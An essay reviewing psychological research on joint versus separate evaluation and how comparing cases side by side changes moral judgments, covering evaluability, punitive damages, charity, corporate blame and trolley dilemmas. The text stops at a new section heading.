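# Joint or separate evaluation: which gives the better moral judgment?

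## What are joint and separate evaluation, and why do they disagree?

Joint evaluation (JE) means judging two or more options or cases side by side. Separate evaluation (SE) means judging one option or case alone, and in SE experiments different people usually see different cases. A juror who hears one lawsuit and decides how much to award the victim is using SE, while a legislator who drafts penalties for forty offences and checks whether they make sense together is using JE.

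Joint and separate evaluation often disagree, and sometimes they produce opposite rankings. Psychologists call it a JE/SE reversal when people rate A above B after seeing each alone, but B above A after seeing both together. *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation* (Lu and Hsee, 2018) reviews reversals in hiring, shopping, health care and moral judgment. Reversals are a more serious problem in moral matters than in shopping, because a court or a regulator has to act on one verdict or the other. AI developers who train systems on human moral judgments face a similar problem, because they have to decide whether to show each rater one case or two.

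Standard theories of rational choice rule out the disagreement because they treat every decision as a comparison. Someone deciding whether to see a film weighs it against the next best use of her evening, even if nobody mentions the alternative. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, gathered the evidence that people do not decide this way. They also pointed out that most real decisions fall between the two modes. A house buyer who starts with a list of houses on the market judges them jointly. If she rejects them all and waits for new ones, she judges each new house separately as it comes up, but compares it with the earlier ones she remembers.

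Joint and separate evaluation are the ends of a continuum, and seeing cases one after another lies somewhere between. Evaluation is purely separate only when a person sees exactly one case. A study that takes its "separate" ratings from people who have already rated other cases will therefore probably understate how far the two modes diverge.

### The two dictionaries

The best-known demonstration comes from Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors looking for a music dictionary in a used bookshop, with between $10 and $50 to spend. Both dictionaries dated from 1993. One had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. One group of students saw both books and said how much they would pay for each. Two other groups each saw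 one book, on the understanding that the shop had no other, and priced that. Read the Sequences, a website that hosts Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, gives the average offers:

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

Among students who saw only one dictionary, the smaller, neat one was valued at $4 more than the bigger one. Among students who saw both, it was valued at $8 less. Hsee's test for a reversal compares these two gaps, and the $12 difference between them is far too large to attribute to chance (t = 4.56, p < .001). The preference for the bigger book in JE is very clear (t = 7.11), but the preference for the neat one in SE is less certain. At p = .1, a gap of at least that size would turn up about one time in ten even if students valued the two books equally. The experiment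 does firmly show that comparing the books made the number of entries count for much more.

All three groups answered the same question, how much they would pay. Psychologists already knew that people can reverse their preferences when the question changes, for instance when they first choose between two gambles and then set a selling price for each. Here the only change was whether students saw both dictionaries or just one. No student contradicted herself, since those who saw a single dictionary didn't rank anything. The ranking in SE comes only from comparing the averages of two groups.

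### Why the ranking flips

Hsee explains the disagreement with the evaluability hypothesis. Evaluability is how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad without something to compare it with. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number of entries is hard to evaluate alone. A torn cover is easy to evaluate alone because people know it is a defect without seeing a second book.

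A student who sees only the bigger dictionary has little idea whether 20,000 entries is a lot, so she treats the figure as roughly neutral. A student in the other group does the same with 10,000. Both therefore judge by the cover, which favours the neat book. A student who sees both books can tell that one has twice as many entries as the other, so the number of entries starts to affect her judgment. The cover still counts, but she learns little more about it by comparing. If she cares enough about entries, and the difference is big enough, she rates the bigger dictionary higher, reversing the order found in separate evaluation.

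Suppose a dictionary's worth to the buyer is u(entries) + v(cover). In SE, u(20,000) and u(10,000) are about equal, so the ranking depends on v alone. In JE, u(20,000) is higher than u(10,000), and the bigger dictionary wins if the difference exceeds v(like new) − v(torn). Reversals of this kind can therefore run in only one direction, with the option that is better on the hard-to-evaluate attribute winning in JE and the option that is better on the easy one winning in SE.

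Whether an attribute is hard to evaluate depends on the judge as well as the attribute. Hsee and colleagues showed this with 294 college students playing admissions officers. Each rated one foreign applicant, Jane, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good) on the strength of her score in an exam the researchers had invented. Some students knew only that higher scores were better. Others also knew that the average was 1,250, and a third group knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400.

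| What the student knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students given no background information rated the worst and best candidates nearly the same. Those who knew the average score separated the two low scores from the two high ones, but did not reliably distinguish between the scores within each pair. Those who knew the range gave a higher rating at each step up in score. None of these students compared Jane with another applicant, but information about the scale helped them judge her score as a second applicant would have.

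People who lack such facts use whatever reference point is available. Hsee (1998) asked students to judge the generosity of a friend who had given them a graduation present. Half imagined receiving a $45 wool scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50. The other half imagined receiving a $55 wool coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. Students rated the scarf-giver as more generous, because $45 is a lot for a scarf and $55 is very little for a coat. So people in SE often still compare, but with the category that the case brings to mind. *Interattribute evaluation theory* (2019) proposes that people who have no reference value for an attribute may also judge it against the option's other attributes.

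*General Evaluability Theory* (Hsee and Zhang, 2010) extends the idea beyond reversals to explain when people respond at all to differences in something they care about, such as income, petrol prices or temperature. In the theory, this depends jointly on three factors: the evaluation mode (JE or SE), the judge's knowledge, such as the information given to participants in the admissions study, and the nature of the attribute, meaning whether people have an inborn sense of its scale or have to learn it. People can tell that a room is uncomfortably cold without comparing it with another, but they have to learn what counts as a good exam score or a large number of dictionary entries. Mode should therefore matter most when the judge has neither an inborn sense of the scale nor knowledge of it.

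Large numbers of deaths look like such a case. In a 1992 study that Hsee and colleagues discuss, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average offers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The study did not include a JE version, but the theory predicts that the number of birds would have mattered more if the same people had seen all three figures. A 1998 study by Frederick and Fischhoff gives some support to this prediction: people who valued several goods of different sizes responded to size much more than people who each valued one.

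### When no reversal should occur

If reversals come from pairing an attribute that is hard to evaluate with one that is easy to evaluate, they should disappear when both attributes are hard or both are easy. Hsee tested both cases.

For the hard pair he used two televisions. One had a "clarity" rating of 90 and a "warranty" rating of 9; the other had 40 and 18. As long as the 98 students knew only that higher was better, both ratings were meaningless, and no reversal appeared. The clearer set drew higher offers in both modes, though reliably so only in JE. Then Hsee told the same students that the warranty rating was the length of the warranty in months. Now one attribute was readable, and the set with the longer warranty moved ahead in SE while the clearer set kept its lead in JE. (The lead in SE was again modest, at p = .12.)

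One CD changer held 5 discs and had total harmonic distortion of .003%. Another held 20 discs and had distortion of .01%. Lower distortion means better sound. Among 202 students, those who saw both machines offered $228 for the better-sounding one and $204 for the 20-disc one. Those who saw only one offered $212 for the better-sounding machine or $256 for the 20-disc one. Hsee gave other students one extra sentence, saying that distortion on the market ranged from .002% (best) to .012% (worst). These students offered more for the better-sounding machine in both modes, by $222 to $186 in joint evaluation and by $222 to $177 in separate evaluation.

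So the informed students in SE gave the answer that students in JE had given without help. In this case at least, the uninformed students in SE had judged wrongly because they lacked a fact, which either a comparison or a sentence of background could supply.

JE can also give the hard attribute more weight without reversing the ranking. Hsee's third pair was two applicants for a programming job in a fictional computer language called KY. One had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. In JE students offered the experienced applicant more, $33,200 a year against $31,200. In SE they offered him $26,800 and the applicant with the high grades $32,700. *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a registered report (a study whose design a journal reviews before the data come in), repeated this experiment. The mode again made a difference,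 but a smaller one. In JE the gap between the applicants was no longer detectable, but it did not reverse. The replicators suspected that their participants' preferences about such applicants had changed since the 1990s, and they also worried that a five-point grade scale confused people used to four points. Either way, the shift in weights looks more reliable than the reversal, which depends on how much the particular judges care about the hard attribute, and that can change with the decade and the sample.

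One of the rival explanations to evaluability bears directly on morality. In 1992, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White first demonstrated a JE/SE reversal by asking people to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over money. When people compared two settlements side by side, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. On the evaluability account, unequal treatment is easy to resent on its own, but $600 is hard to judge without $500 to compare it with. Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni later proposed the rival explanation, that SE gives people leeway to follow what they want, here equal treatment, while JE pushes them towards what they think they should do, here taking the larger sum.

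Hsee and colleagues grant that this account suits the fairness studies. But they object that one often cannot say in advance which attribute is the "want" and which the "should", and that the account does not explain why a sentence about harmonic distortion eliminates a reversal. Still, the modes may differ in more than evaluability. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* cites evidence that people in JE take longer, make more attribute-by-attribute comparisons, and reason more from quantities and less from feeling. If that is right, giving people in separate evaluation the missing facts would narrow the gap between the modes but not always close it.

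### Four standards for a better judgment

Knowing why the modes disagree does not settle which to believe. *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), by the Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein, leaves open whether either mode is reliable. Calling one mode's moral judgment better requires a standard, and there are four plausible ones.

A judgment may be better because it coheres with the person's other judgments. The usual check is a coherence test, in which people see the cases together and say whether the judgments they made separately still seem right. This favors JE, since only someone who has both cases in view can notice that the judgments clash. But in pure SE, as with the bookshop students, the clash may exist only across the group, or across the verdicts a court system collects, one from each jury. A set of judgments can also be coherent and still be wrong throughout.

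Another standard is whether the judgment predicts how the people affected will fare, and this can favour SE. People often compare several options and then live with just one. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that people mispredict their own experience as a result, because differences that seem large in comparison may be barely noticeable when they live with one option. Hsee and colleagues had already advised that JE is probably better for finding the objectively most valuable option, while SE may be better when the aim is a good experience and the person will have that experience without a rival option in sight. How far this advice applies to moral cases depends on how much of morality concerns what people feel.

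A judgment may also be better because the person endorses it on reflection. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* uses this standard in defining the bias as weighting an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate when other criteria would seem more relevant after reflection. A student who let a torn cover outweigh 10,000 extra entries would presumably change her mind once she thought about it. But she also has to reflect in one mode or the other. If she reflects by calling a second dictionary to mind, she has moved into JE, so her endorsement of the JE verdict is not independent evidence for it.

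The last standard is that the judgment responds to what matters morally and not to presentation. Consumer experiments can test this clearly. Hsee had students price ice cream on a beach, and among those who saw only one serving, offers were higher for 7 ounces heaped in a 5-ounce cup than for 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup. The 8-ounce serving had more ice cream and a bigger cup, so the SE prices were in the wrong order. Students who saw both servings offered more for the larger one. Moral cases seldom have an agreed measure like ounces. People dispute whether the number of victims, the wrongdoer's intention or the cruelty of the act should decide the judgment, and a judge who does not know which of these matters cannot tell which mode responded to it. JE can also be affected by presentation, because somebody has to choose the second case.

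## How do moral judgments change when cases are compared?

In Bazerman, Loewenstein and White's study of a dispute between neighbours, 75% of the people who compared the settlements from one homeowner's side preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. This does not prove that comparison brings out greed. The unequal settlement gives the homeowner $100 more than the even split and the neighbour $300 more, so a selfish person would take it, and so would someone who cared equally about both households. Only a person who minded the inequality itself, or minded getting less than the neighbour, would turn it down, so the 75% could contain any mixture of greed and goodwill. Comparison led people to give less weight to equality and more to money, including the homeowner's own, but nothing in the result suggests that it made anyone more impartial.

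In 1994 Bazerman and other colleagues ran the same test on MBA students, using two job offers. One paid $75,000 a year, the same as classmates would earn. The other paid $85,000, but classmates would earn $95,000. Students who saw the offers separately were more likely to accept the equal one, while those who saw both were more likely to accept the higher salary. Both the student and the classmates earn more under the unequal offer, so this experiment can't separate self-interest from goodwill either. Separating them would require an option in which the person judging gains what someone else loses.

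In a 1993 experiment, Irwin, Slovic and colleagues asked people about improving Denver's air quality and about adding a video recorder to their own television. When people priced the two separately, most were willing to pay more for the video recorder. When they had to choose one, they overwhelmingly chose the clean air. Hsee and colleagues suggest that choosing the video recorder feels selfish because it puts a small private benefit ahead of a whole city, whereas someone pricing clean air alone may think only of what it is worth to her. Comparison can therefore make people's choices more or less self-interested, depending on what the second option makes them notice.

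### Sick people and coral reefs

In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) compared concern for people with concern for nature. One problem was the damage that cyanide fishing does to coral reefs in Asia, and the other was a rise in multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, among the elderly. Each participant judged one problem without knowing that another was coming. The researchers then showed them the other problem and told them to consider both before answering. The order of the problems varied between participants.

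The ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 6, come from 100 visitors to the Exploratorium, a museum in San Francisco. The dollar offers come from 261 jury-eligible residents of Austin, Texas.

| | Judged first, alone | Judged second, with both in view |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction from contributing: reefs | 3.54 | 3.24 |
| Satisfaction from contributing: myeloma | 2.84 | 4.18 |
| Importance: reefs | 3.78 | 3.62 |
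| Importance: myeloma | 3.24 | 4.26 |
| Willing to pay: reefs | $45 | $59 |
| Willing to pay: myeloma | $69 | $109 |

On both ratings, the reefs score higher when people judge each problem alone, and the cancer scores higher when they see both. Another 130 Austin residents rated their satisfaction, and their ratings showed the same reversal. The right-hand column is not quite joint evaluation, because participants had already committed to an answer about the other problem.

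Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a lone problem against others of its own kind. Cyanide fishing looks serious among ecological problems, while this cancer looks minor among threats to public health. Most people also think that human illness should come before damage to nature, but that belief affects their judgment only when they see a problem of each kind together.

The two groups may never have disagreed. People will call a bald eagle big and a small car small without believing that the eagle is larger than the car. Similarly, "important" may mean "important for an ecological problem", in which case a higher rating for the reefs is weak evidence of how anyone would rank reefs against cancer. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the meaning of a dollar amount doesn't shift with context as an adjective's does, and that the dollar offers changed too. That is a fair reply,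 but the offers prove less than the ratings seem to, because cancer was ahead by $24 even in separate evaluation and the comparison only widened its lead to $50. Some of the reversal in the ratings may come from how people use words.

*Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) reports a similar but larger study of 1,035 jury-eligible adults from Travis County, Texas. One pair of cases set a programme for detecting skin cancer in farm workers against a fund to protect dolphin breeding grounds. According to Sunstein's later summary, people who saw only one cause expected more satisfaction from giving to the dolphins but offered about the same amount of money to either, while people who saw both expected much more satisfaction from helping the farm workers and wanted to pay far more to do so. The two teams shared most of their members and Austin is in Travis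 County, so the samples may overlap, and the dolphin result is not clearly an independent confirmation.

There is better evidence that judgments change because the cases being compared come from different categories. In 1994 Kahneman and Ritov constructed seven pairs, each with one ecological and one public health problem. Some people went through a list of 12 to 14 problems and stated how much they would pay to address each. Others were told that the budget would cover only one of the two projects in a pair and chose which to keep. Of those who named different sums for the two problems, 41% put health higher, but when people had to choose, they chose health 66% of the time. The difference between naming a sum and choosing could cause such a gap by itself, but the two tasks gave similar results for five other pairs in which both problems came from the same category.

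### The injured child and the fraud

The clearest reversal in dollar awards involves punitive damages, which a jury can add to a victim's compensation to punish the wrongdoer. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein gave 114 jury-eligible citizens one or both of two cases. The first involved a child seriously hurt because of a faulty child-safety cap, and the second a business fraud. Participants learned that the court had already awarded compensation of $500,000 for the injury and $10 million for the fraud.

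| Median punitive award | Injured child | Business fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | $2 million | $5 million |
| Judged together | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

Among those who saw both cases, 75% set the higher award for the child's injury. Comparison barely changed the injury award but cut the fraud award by nine-tenths. The researchers suspect that juries punish financial cases heavily because the compensation is large and serves as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. If so, comparison weakened the anchor's influence here. People found the fraud less outrageous when they saw it beside a badly hurt child.

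### Charities and victims

Results on charitable giving also fit the evaluability hypothesis. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* concerns charities that differ in overhead (the share of income spent on administration) and in the number of lives they save for the money. People who saw a single charity gave more when its overhead was low, while people who saw two together gave more to the one that saved more lives. Kogut and Ritov (2005) found a related reversal with victims. People were willing to give more for one identified victim than for a group when they saw either alone, but more for the group when they saw both together.

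Comparison may also tilt people towards a cause they already favour, although both results make it look like a simple correction, since most donors presumably want to save more people. In *How decision context changes the balance between cost and benefit* (Caserotti, Rubaltelli and Slovic, 2019), people who saw two appeals at once perceived more benefit and less cost in helping the cause they ranked as more important. They may have seen more benefit because they better appreciated what the money would do. But the perceived cost fell whether or not the cause was really the cheaper one, so comparison seems to have distorted their judgment of cost.

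### The company that lets another company do it

In 2005 Merck, a large drug company, sold the rights to two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm called Ovation. Ovation raised the price, and some patients' monthly bills rose from $160 to $1,100. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) based an experiment on this case to test whether people blame a company less when another company carries out the harmful step.

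In their version, company X makes a cancer drug for $2.50 a pill and sells it for $3. In the direct case, X raises the price to $9. In the indirect case, X sells the rights to company Y for $12 million, and Y raises the price to $15 to recover its costs. The indirect case is worse for patients. The researchers recruited 150 people online and divided them into three groups. Two groups saw one case each and rated X's behaviour from 1 (not at all unethical) to 10 (very unethical). The direct price rise scored 6.85 and the indirect one 5.05.

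The third group saw both cases and rated in which one X had behaved more unethically, on a scale from −5 (the direct case was much worse) through 0 (the two were equal) to +5 (the indirect case was much worse). The average was +0.94, so the ranking reversed. The difference was small, and the answers varied so much (the standard deviation was 2.76) that some people must still have thought the direct price rise worse.

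A second experiment, with 165 people on or near the Harvard campus, used a story about contaminated land. A developer either cleans up 40% of the toxic waste and builds houses, or sells the land to a lesser-known developer who builds houses and cleans up nothing. Judged alone, the partial clean-up was rated 7.09 for unethical behaviour and the sale 5.80. When people judged the two together, they rated the sale worse, at +1.17. A third experiment, with 69 people, used a coal-fired plant that turns down its pollution controls. Paharia and colleagues report that, across the three experiments, acting through another company softened people's judgments in separate evaluation but not in joint evaluation.

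Two features of the design limit what one can conclude. First, the joint group answered a different question from the other two groups, so Paharia and colleagues counted a reversal only if each mode gave a statistically reliable result in its own direction, which is a stricter test than usual. More importantly, the indirect case differed from the direct case in two ways, since it involved a second company and did more harm. The researchers combined these differences on purpose, to produce a reversal. People in joint evaluation might therefore have stopped caring about indirectness, or they might have cared as much as before and decided that a $15 pill mattered more.

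Later experiments in the same work kept the harm equal, and indirectness still softened judgments. People's doubts about whether the first company knew what would happen, or could control it, did not fully explain this. Under conditions that favour reflection, people gave weight to indirectness only as far as it was a sign of less foreknowledge or less control. So when people reflect, they seem to excuse the first company only if they find a reason why the second company's involvement should matter.

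### One life against three or five

Trolley dilemmas are the hardest test of the idea that comparing cases makes people attend to consequences, because many people reject the option that saves the most lives. In these dilemmas, a runaway train will kill several people unless someone intervenes in a way that kills one. Most people would divert the train onto a side track where it kills one person, but most would not drop a man in front of the train to stop it, even though the number of deaths is the same.

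The doctrine of double effect explains this pair of verdicts. It permits causing harm as a foreseen side effect but forbids using someone's death as the means of saving others. Two simpler principles compete with it. Utilitarianism recommends whichever act has the best outcome, so it favours intervening in both cases, while a rule against actively harming anyone forbids intervening in either.

In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (2017), Barak-Corren, Tsay, Cushman and Bazerman designed a comparison in which each principle favors a different choice. They recruited 300 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group could flip a switch to divert a boxcar, killing one workman and saving three. A second group could flip a switch that opened a trapdoor and dropped a large man in front of the boxcar, killing him and saving five. A third group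 faced both scenes and had time to flip only one switch, or could flip neither. All three groups answered the question "What would you do?"

| | Drop one to save five | Divert to kill one and save three | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop case alone | 41% | – | 59% |
| Divert case alone | – | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Both cases at once | 45% | 18.1% | 37.2% |

Diverting was much more popular than dropping when people saw one case, and much less popular when they saw both. Much of this reversal would happen even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose that everyone willing to drop a man to save five would also divert a train to save three, and that people willing to do either pick the switch that saves more lives when they can flip only one. Then, when people see both cases, the 41% who accept dropping in separate evaluation will drop, the 34.5% who accept only diverting (75.5% minus 41%) will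 divert, and the remaining 24.5% will do nothing, so dropping comes out ahead.

The real change is the gap between that prediction and what people did. Diverting was about 16 points lower than predicted, inaction about 13 points higher and dropping about 4 points higher. By this measure, most of the shift was from diverting to doing nothing. The statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the main result. The rise in inaction, from 24.5% to 37.2%, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .051), and the rise in dropping, from 41% to 45%, is well within chance. Barak-Corren and Bazerman conclude that utilitarian reasoning did not get significantly stronger in joint evaluation.

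Their explanation is that people who face both cases look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, but the doctrine of double effect is harder. In a 2006 study by Cushman and colleagues, a large majority of people who had judged the two kinds of case differently could not justify the difference, and only a small minority clearly appealed to intention. If people in JE use whatever rule they can state, some will choose inaction, and comparison will have made them more restrictive. Studies that showed the dilemmas one after another also suggest that comparison can have this effect. Barak-Corren and Bazerman cite three, including Lombrozo (2009), in which people found diverting the train less acceptable after they had considered pushing a man off a footbridge.

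A further experiment removed the option of doing nothing. Forced to choose between two harmful acts, people preferred the one that saved more lives, though they found it more aversive. This fits the idea that many people who choose inaction do so to avoid a hard decision, not because they hold a firm rule against causing harm.

The trolley experiment also shows that the term "joint evaluation" can cover two different tasks. In the divert case alone, the only people in danger are the three on the track. In the combined case, someone who diverts the boxcar leaves five others to die whom she could have saved. She might consistently think diverting is right when it is the only possible rescue and wrong when a bigger one is available. Comparing two separate cases, as in the drug company experiment, gives a person more information, but having to choose between two rescues changes what she is doing.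 *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* treats forced choice as distinct from both separate and joint evaluation, which is the safer practice.

### What gains weight in a comparison

In some experiments, including the charity ones and probably the drug company one, comparing cases makes people give more weight to numbers. The same happened in a 1993 study of elections by Lowenthal, which Hsee and colleagues describe. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People who saw only one candidate rated the clean one higher, but people who saw both voted for the one who would create more jobs.

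Other experiments don't fit this pattern. In the case of the injured child, people gave less weight to the larger financial loss when they compared the cases. The reefs and the cancer came with no comparable quantities, and comparison gave more weight to the belief that people matter more than nature. In the trolley experiment, a rule against harming gained at least as much weight as the lives did. A better generalisation is that comparison makes a person consider whatever separates the two cases, which stays in the background when they see only one. Often this is the size of the harm, but it can also be the kind of victim, the person's own pay, or the need for one rule that covers both cases.

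The choice of experiments probably exaggerates the link between comparison and numbers. A researcher who wants a reversal needs an attribute that is hard to evaluate alone, and a quantity is the obvious candidate. Paharia and colleagues paired indirectness with greater harm for this reason. If most researchers choose a quantity, most published reversals will show comparison giving numbers more weight. Because the cases were chosen to produce reversals, these experiments also don't show how often the ranking of two ordinary moral cases would reverse.

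A reversal does not by itself show which verdict is mistaken, because people who accept the same data can still disagree about what should count. Someone who thinks human health comes first will say that people who judged the dolphins alone forgot about sick farm workers. Someone who thinks an animal's suffering matters as much as a person's can reply that the comparison triggered a prejudice.

The drug company looks like an easier case, because hardly anyone thinks a mob boss is less guilty for hiring a killer than for pulling the trigger. But a mob boss knows what the killer will do, whereas the story in the experiment doesn't say whether company X expected Y to charge $15. People who assumed that it didn't had some reason to be lenient. In the trolley case, people who saw both dilemmas were less likely to support the doctrine of double effect, perhaps because they couldn't put it into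 words. That loss of support is weak evidence against the doctrine, since people follow rules of grammar that they can't state. Utilitarians will welcome the change, while defenders of the doctrine will say that comparison led people to disregard a sound distinction.

For punitive damages, at least, leaving the question open has clear consequences. Courts hear such cases one at a time, so if real juries behave like the people in the experiment, they will punish the fraud more heavily than the injury to the child. Yet three-quarters of the people who saw both cases thought the injury deserved more.

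## Does a lone case lack context that a good judgment needs?

Sunstein and colleagues, the team behind *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, think that something has gone wrong when juries punish a fraud more heavily than an injury to a child, even if each jury did its job well. The final version of their article came out in 2002. Its argument has three premises:

1. People who judge a case alone judge it against other cases of the same kind.
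2. Judgments made in this way add up to a pattern that the same people would reject if they saw it whole.
3. A pattern of punishments that doesn't make sense as a whole is unjust.

If all three are true, a legal system that decides punishments one at a time will produce injustice. Jurors who hear a single fraud case think of other frauds, which gives them some context, but nothing reminds them that there are worse kinds of wrong.

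### Judging a case against its own kind

Sunstein and colleagues give the example of a six-year-old whose pyjamas catch fire while he is playing with matches. He suffers bad burns, spends weeks in hospital and needs months of physical therapy. They expect most people to call the harm "very severe" without hesitation, although nobody has told them what to compare it with. An elderly woman who slips in the bath and sprains her ankle would get a much milder rating. They attribute this to people thinking of other household accidents, and not of ruined reputations or a decline in dolphin numbers.

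People call an eagle large and a cabin small because they compare each with others of its kind. The researchers claim that feelings, and not just words, work this way. A dinner guest who insults the hostess can provoke more anger than a public official whose misconduct does far more harm, because people compare the guest's rudeness with the manners of other dinner guests.

Mark Kelman, a law professor, accepts this much in *Problematic perhaps, but not irrational*, one of the published responses to the article. He compares the effect to an optical illusion in which a circle looks bigger among small circles than it does among large ones. People who see the illusion haven't misunderstood a question about size. Kelman and the four researchers disagree about what follows from this.

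Some of the inconsistency in real awards comes from turning outrage into dollars, not from which other cases come to mind. When small groups rate their outrage at a personal injury case on a scale from 0 to 6, one group's rating predicts another's well, but their dollar awards don't. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, reports that a group that rates a company's conduct at 4 might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million, because people share no rate for converting outrage into money. Two juries can therefore agree on which of two cases is worse, and the less serious one can still receive the larger award. Kelman points out that such juries differ only in how they translate their outrage, and that nobody's judgment has reversed. He is right, but the defendant in the less serious case still pays more. More context would help here too, since in experiments on brightness and loudness,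 people's ratings agree much better once the experimenter assigns a number to one reference light or sound.

### Would people reject the pattern?

Sunstein and colleagues also applied the coherence test to punitive damages in the study where they asked Texans about farm workers and dolphins. Each person judged one case and then a second case of a different kind, with compensation fixed at $500,000 in every case. Averaged over three physical injury cases, the median punitive award was $1 million when people judged the injury first and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly.

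In both experiments, comparison shifted the awards in favour of the injured person. In the earlier one, with the injured child, it did so by lowering the fraud award, and in the later one by raising the injured person's award. Even if people who compare cases rank them correctly, they do not seem to learn from the comparison how large either award should be.

The experiment gives only indirect support to the claim that people would reject their own pattern. After the comparison, participants set an award for the new case, but they did not say whether they wanted to withdraw the first award. The researchers observed a shift and inferred the rejection from it.

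They also use the coherence test in two forms. Sometimes they ask whether separate judgments still make sense together, which gives the final say to people who are comparing cases. Elsewhere they ask only whether two cases have the same ranking in SE as in JE, which treats the modes equally. If the rankings differ, the judgments fail this second test, but it doesn't show which ranking to discard. Choosing the JE ranking requires a further reason, and they offer the belief that most people, in most conditions, have more confidence in judgments made with a wider view. That is plausible, but they present no data for it, and people can be confident in judgments that are wrong.

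Some evidence comes from real courts. In *Reconciling experimental incoherence with real-world coherence in punitive damages*, Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells doubted that the legal system could be as incoherent as the experiments suggest, since such a system ought to be close to collapse. But they also tested the theory's prediction that judges, who see many kinds of case, act more like people in joint evaluation than juries, which see only one. Among juries, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was about the same whether or not the case involved bodily injury. Among judges, the ratio was much higher in injury cases, where it even exceeded that of juries, a result the theory predicts but few people would have guessed.

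Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells call this modest support. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002), in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, think the support is stronger, because the test left out how outrageous each defendant's conduct was and could easily have failed for that reason. Still, they know of no direct evidence that judges spontaneously compare cases across categories. The parties also have some say in whether a judge or a jury hears a case, so judge and jury cases may differ in ways unrelated to comparison.

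### Is an incoherent pattern unjust?

Sunstein and colleagues assume two claims "without defending them in any detail". The first, which they call self-evident, is that incoherent punishments are unjust. The second is that society should respond when the public would not think that outcomes fit together. In support, they only ask, rhetorically, how anyone could back a system whose results don't make sense together.

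When a lesser wrong draws a larger award than a graver one, the mismatch may come from one bad award and not be a second injustice. Suppose the right award is $5 million against a company that cheats a business partner and $8 million against a company that maims a child, but juries award $5 million and $2 million. The child's family can understandably complain that the courts have treated the injury as the lesser wrong. But the fraud award is correct, and the injury award would be too low even if no fraud had ever come to court. A judge could also remove the mismatch by cutting the fraud award to $1 million, but then both awards would be wrong.

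A weaker premise, that an incoherent pattern contains at least one wrong punishment, would be easier to defend. It would be enough for most of the reforms the researchers want, since anyone who found a mismatch would have a reason to review both awards. But it assumes that people rank the cases correctly when they compare them. Without that assumption, the fraud may deserve the larger award, and the comparison may have misled people. The premise therefore can't be used to prove that joint evaluation is reliable.

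The researchers write that society should tolerate some incoherence if the alternative is a coherent set of biased awards. They mention that judges could make awards more consistent but might favour defendants.

*Is Incoherence Outrageous?* concedes that most people don't mind incoherence very much. It imagines a presidential candidate with overwhelming data showing that punitive awards for some kinds of wrong are far too low compared with others, and doubts that a speech about it would attract much attention. This fits badly with the claim that people would reject the pattern if they saw it, since the speech would show it to them. Public indifference doesn't make an injustice any smaller, but an argument that falls back on this point needs some reason other than public opinion for calling the pattern unjust.

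### Keeping things in proportion

Kelman's main objection is that people may often judge better without a global view. Writing soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he noticed that events that would normally have upset people, such as a child cheating at school or a garage overcharging for a repair, seemed trivial because people were judging them against the worst thing they knew of. He calls this a temporary madness. Someone who answers every misfortune with "It's not cancer" has blunted feelings and may respond less reasonably as a result. Kelman grants that a sense of proportion is useful, but nobody has shown how much is best. He also does not think a judgment is irrational merely because it changes when someone mentions a worse case.

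In their reply, Sunstein and colleagues say they never claimed otherwise. They do not think people who judge within a category are irrational, and they agree that staying within one may sometimes improve people's judgments. They hold only that incoherence is a problem in punishment, and that the law should correct the most conspicuous anomalies.

Kelman's examples concern how strongly to react to one event, while a dispute about penalties concerns which of two wrongs deserves the larger one. A mother can be angrier at her son for cheating than at a distant government for starting a war, without believing that cheating is worse. Her anger is part of bringing up her son, and it doesn't have to fit on one scale with her other reactions. Fines and damages are different because the law expresses them all in dollars, so anyone can compare them. Kelman's objection is therefore weaker against comparing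 punishments than against the general idea that wider context always improves a judgment. That idea looks false, and defenders of JE shouldn't rely on it.

### Penalties that only look inconsistent

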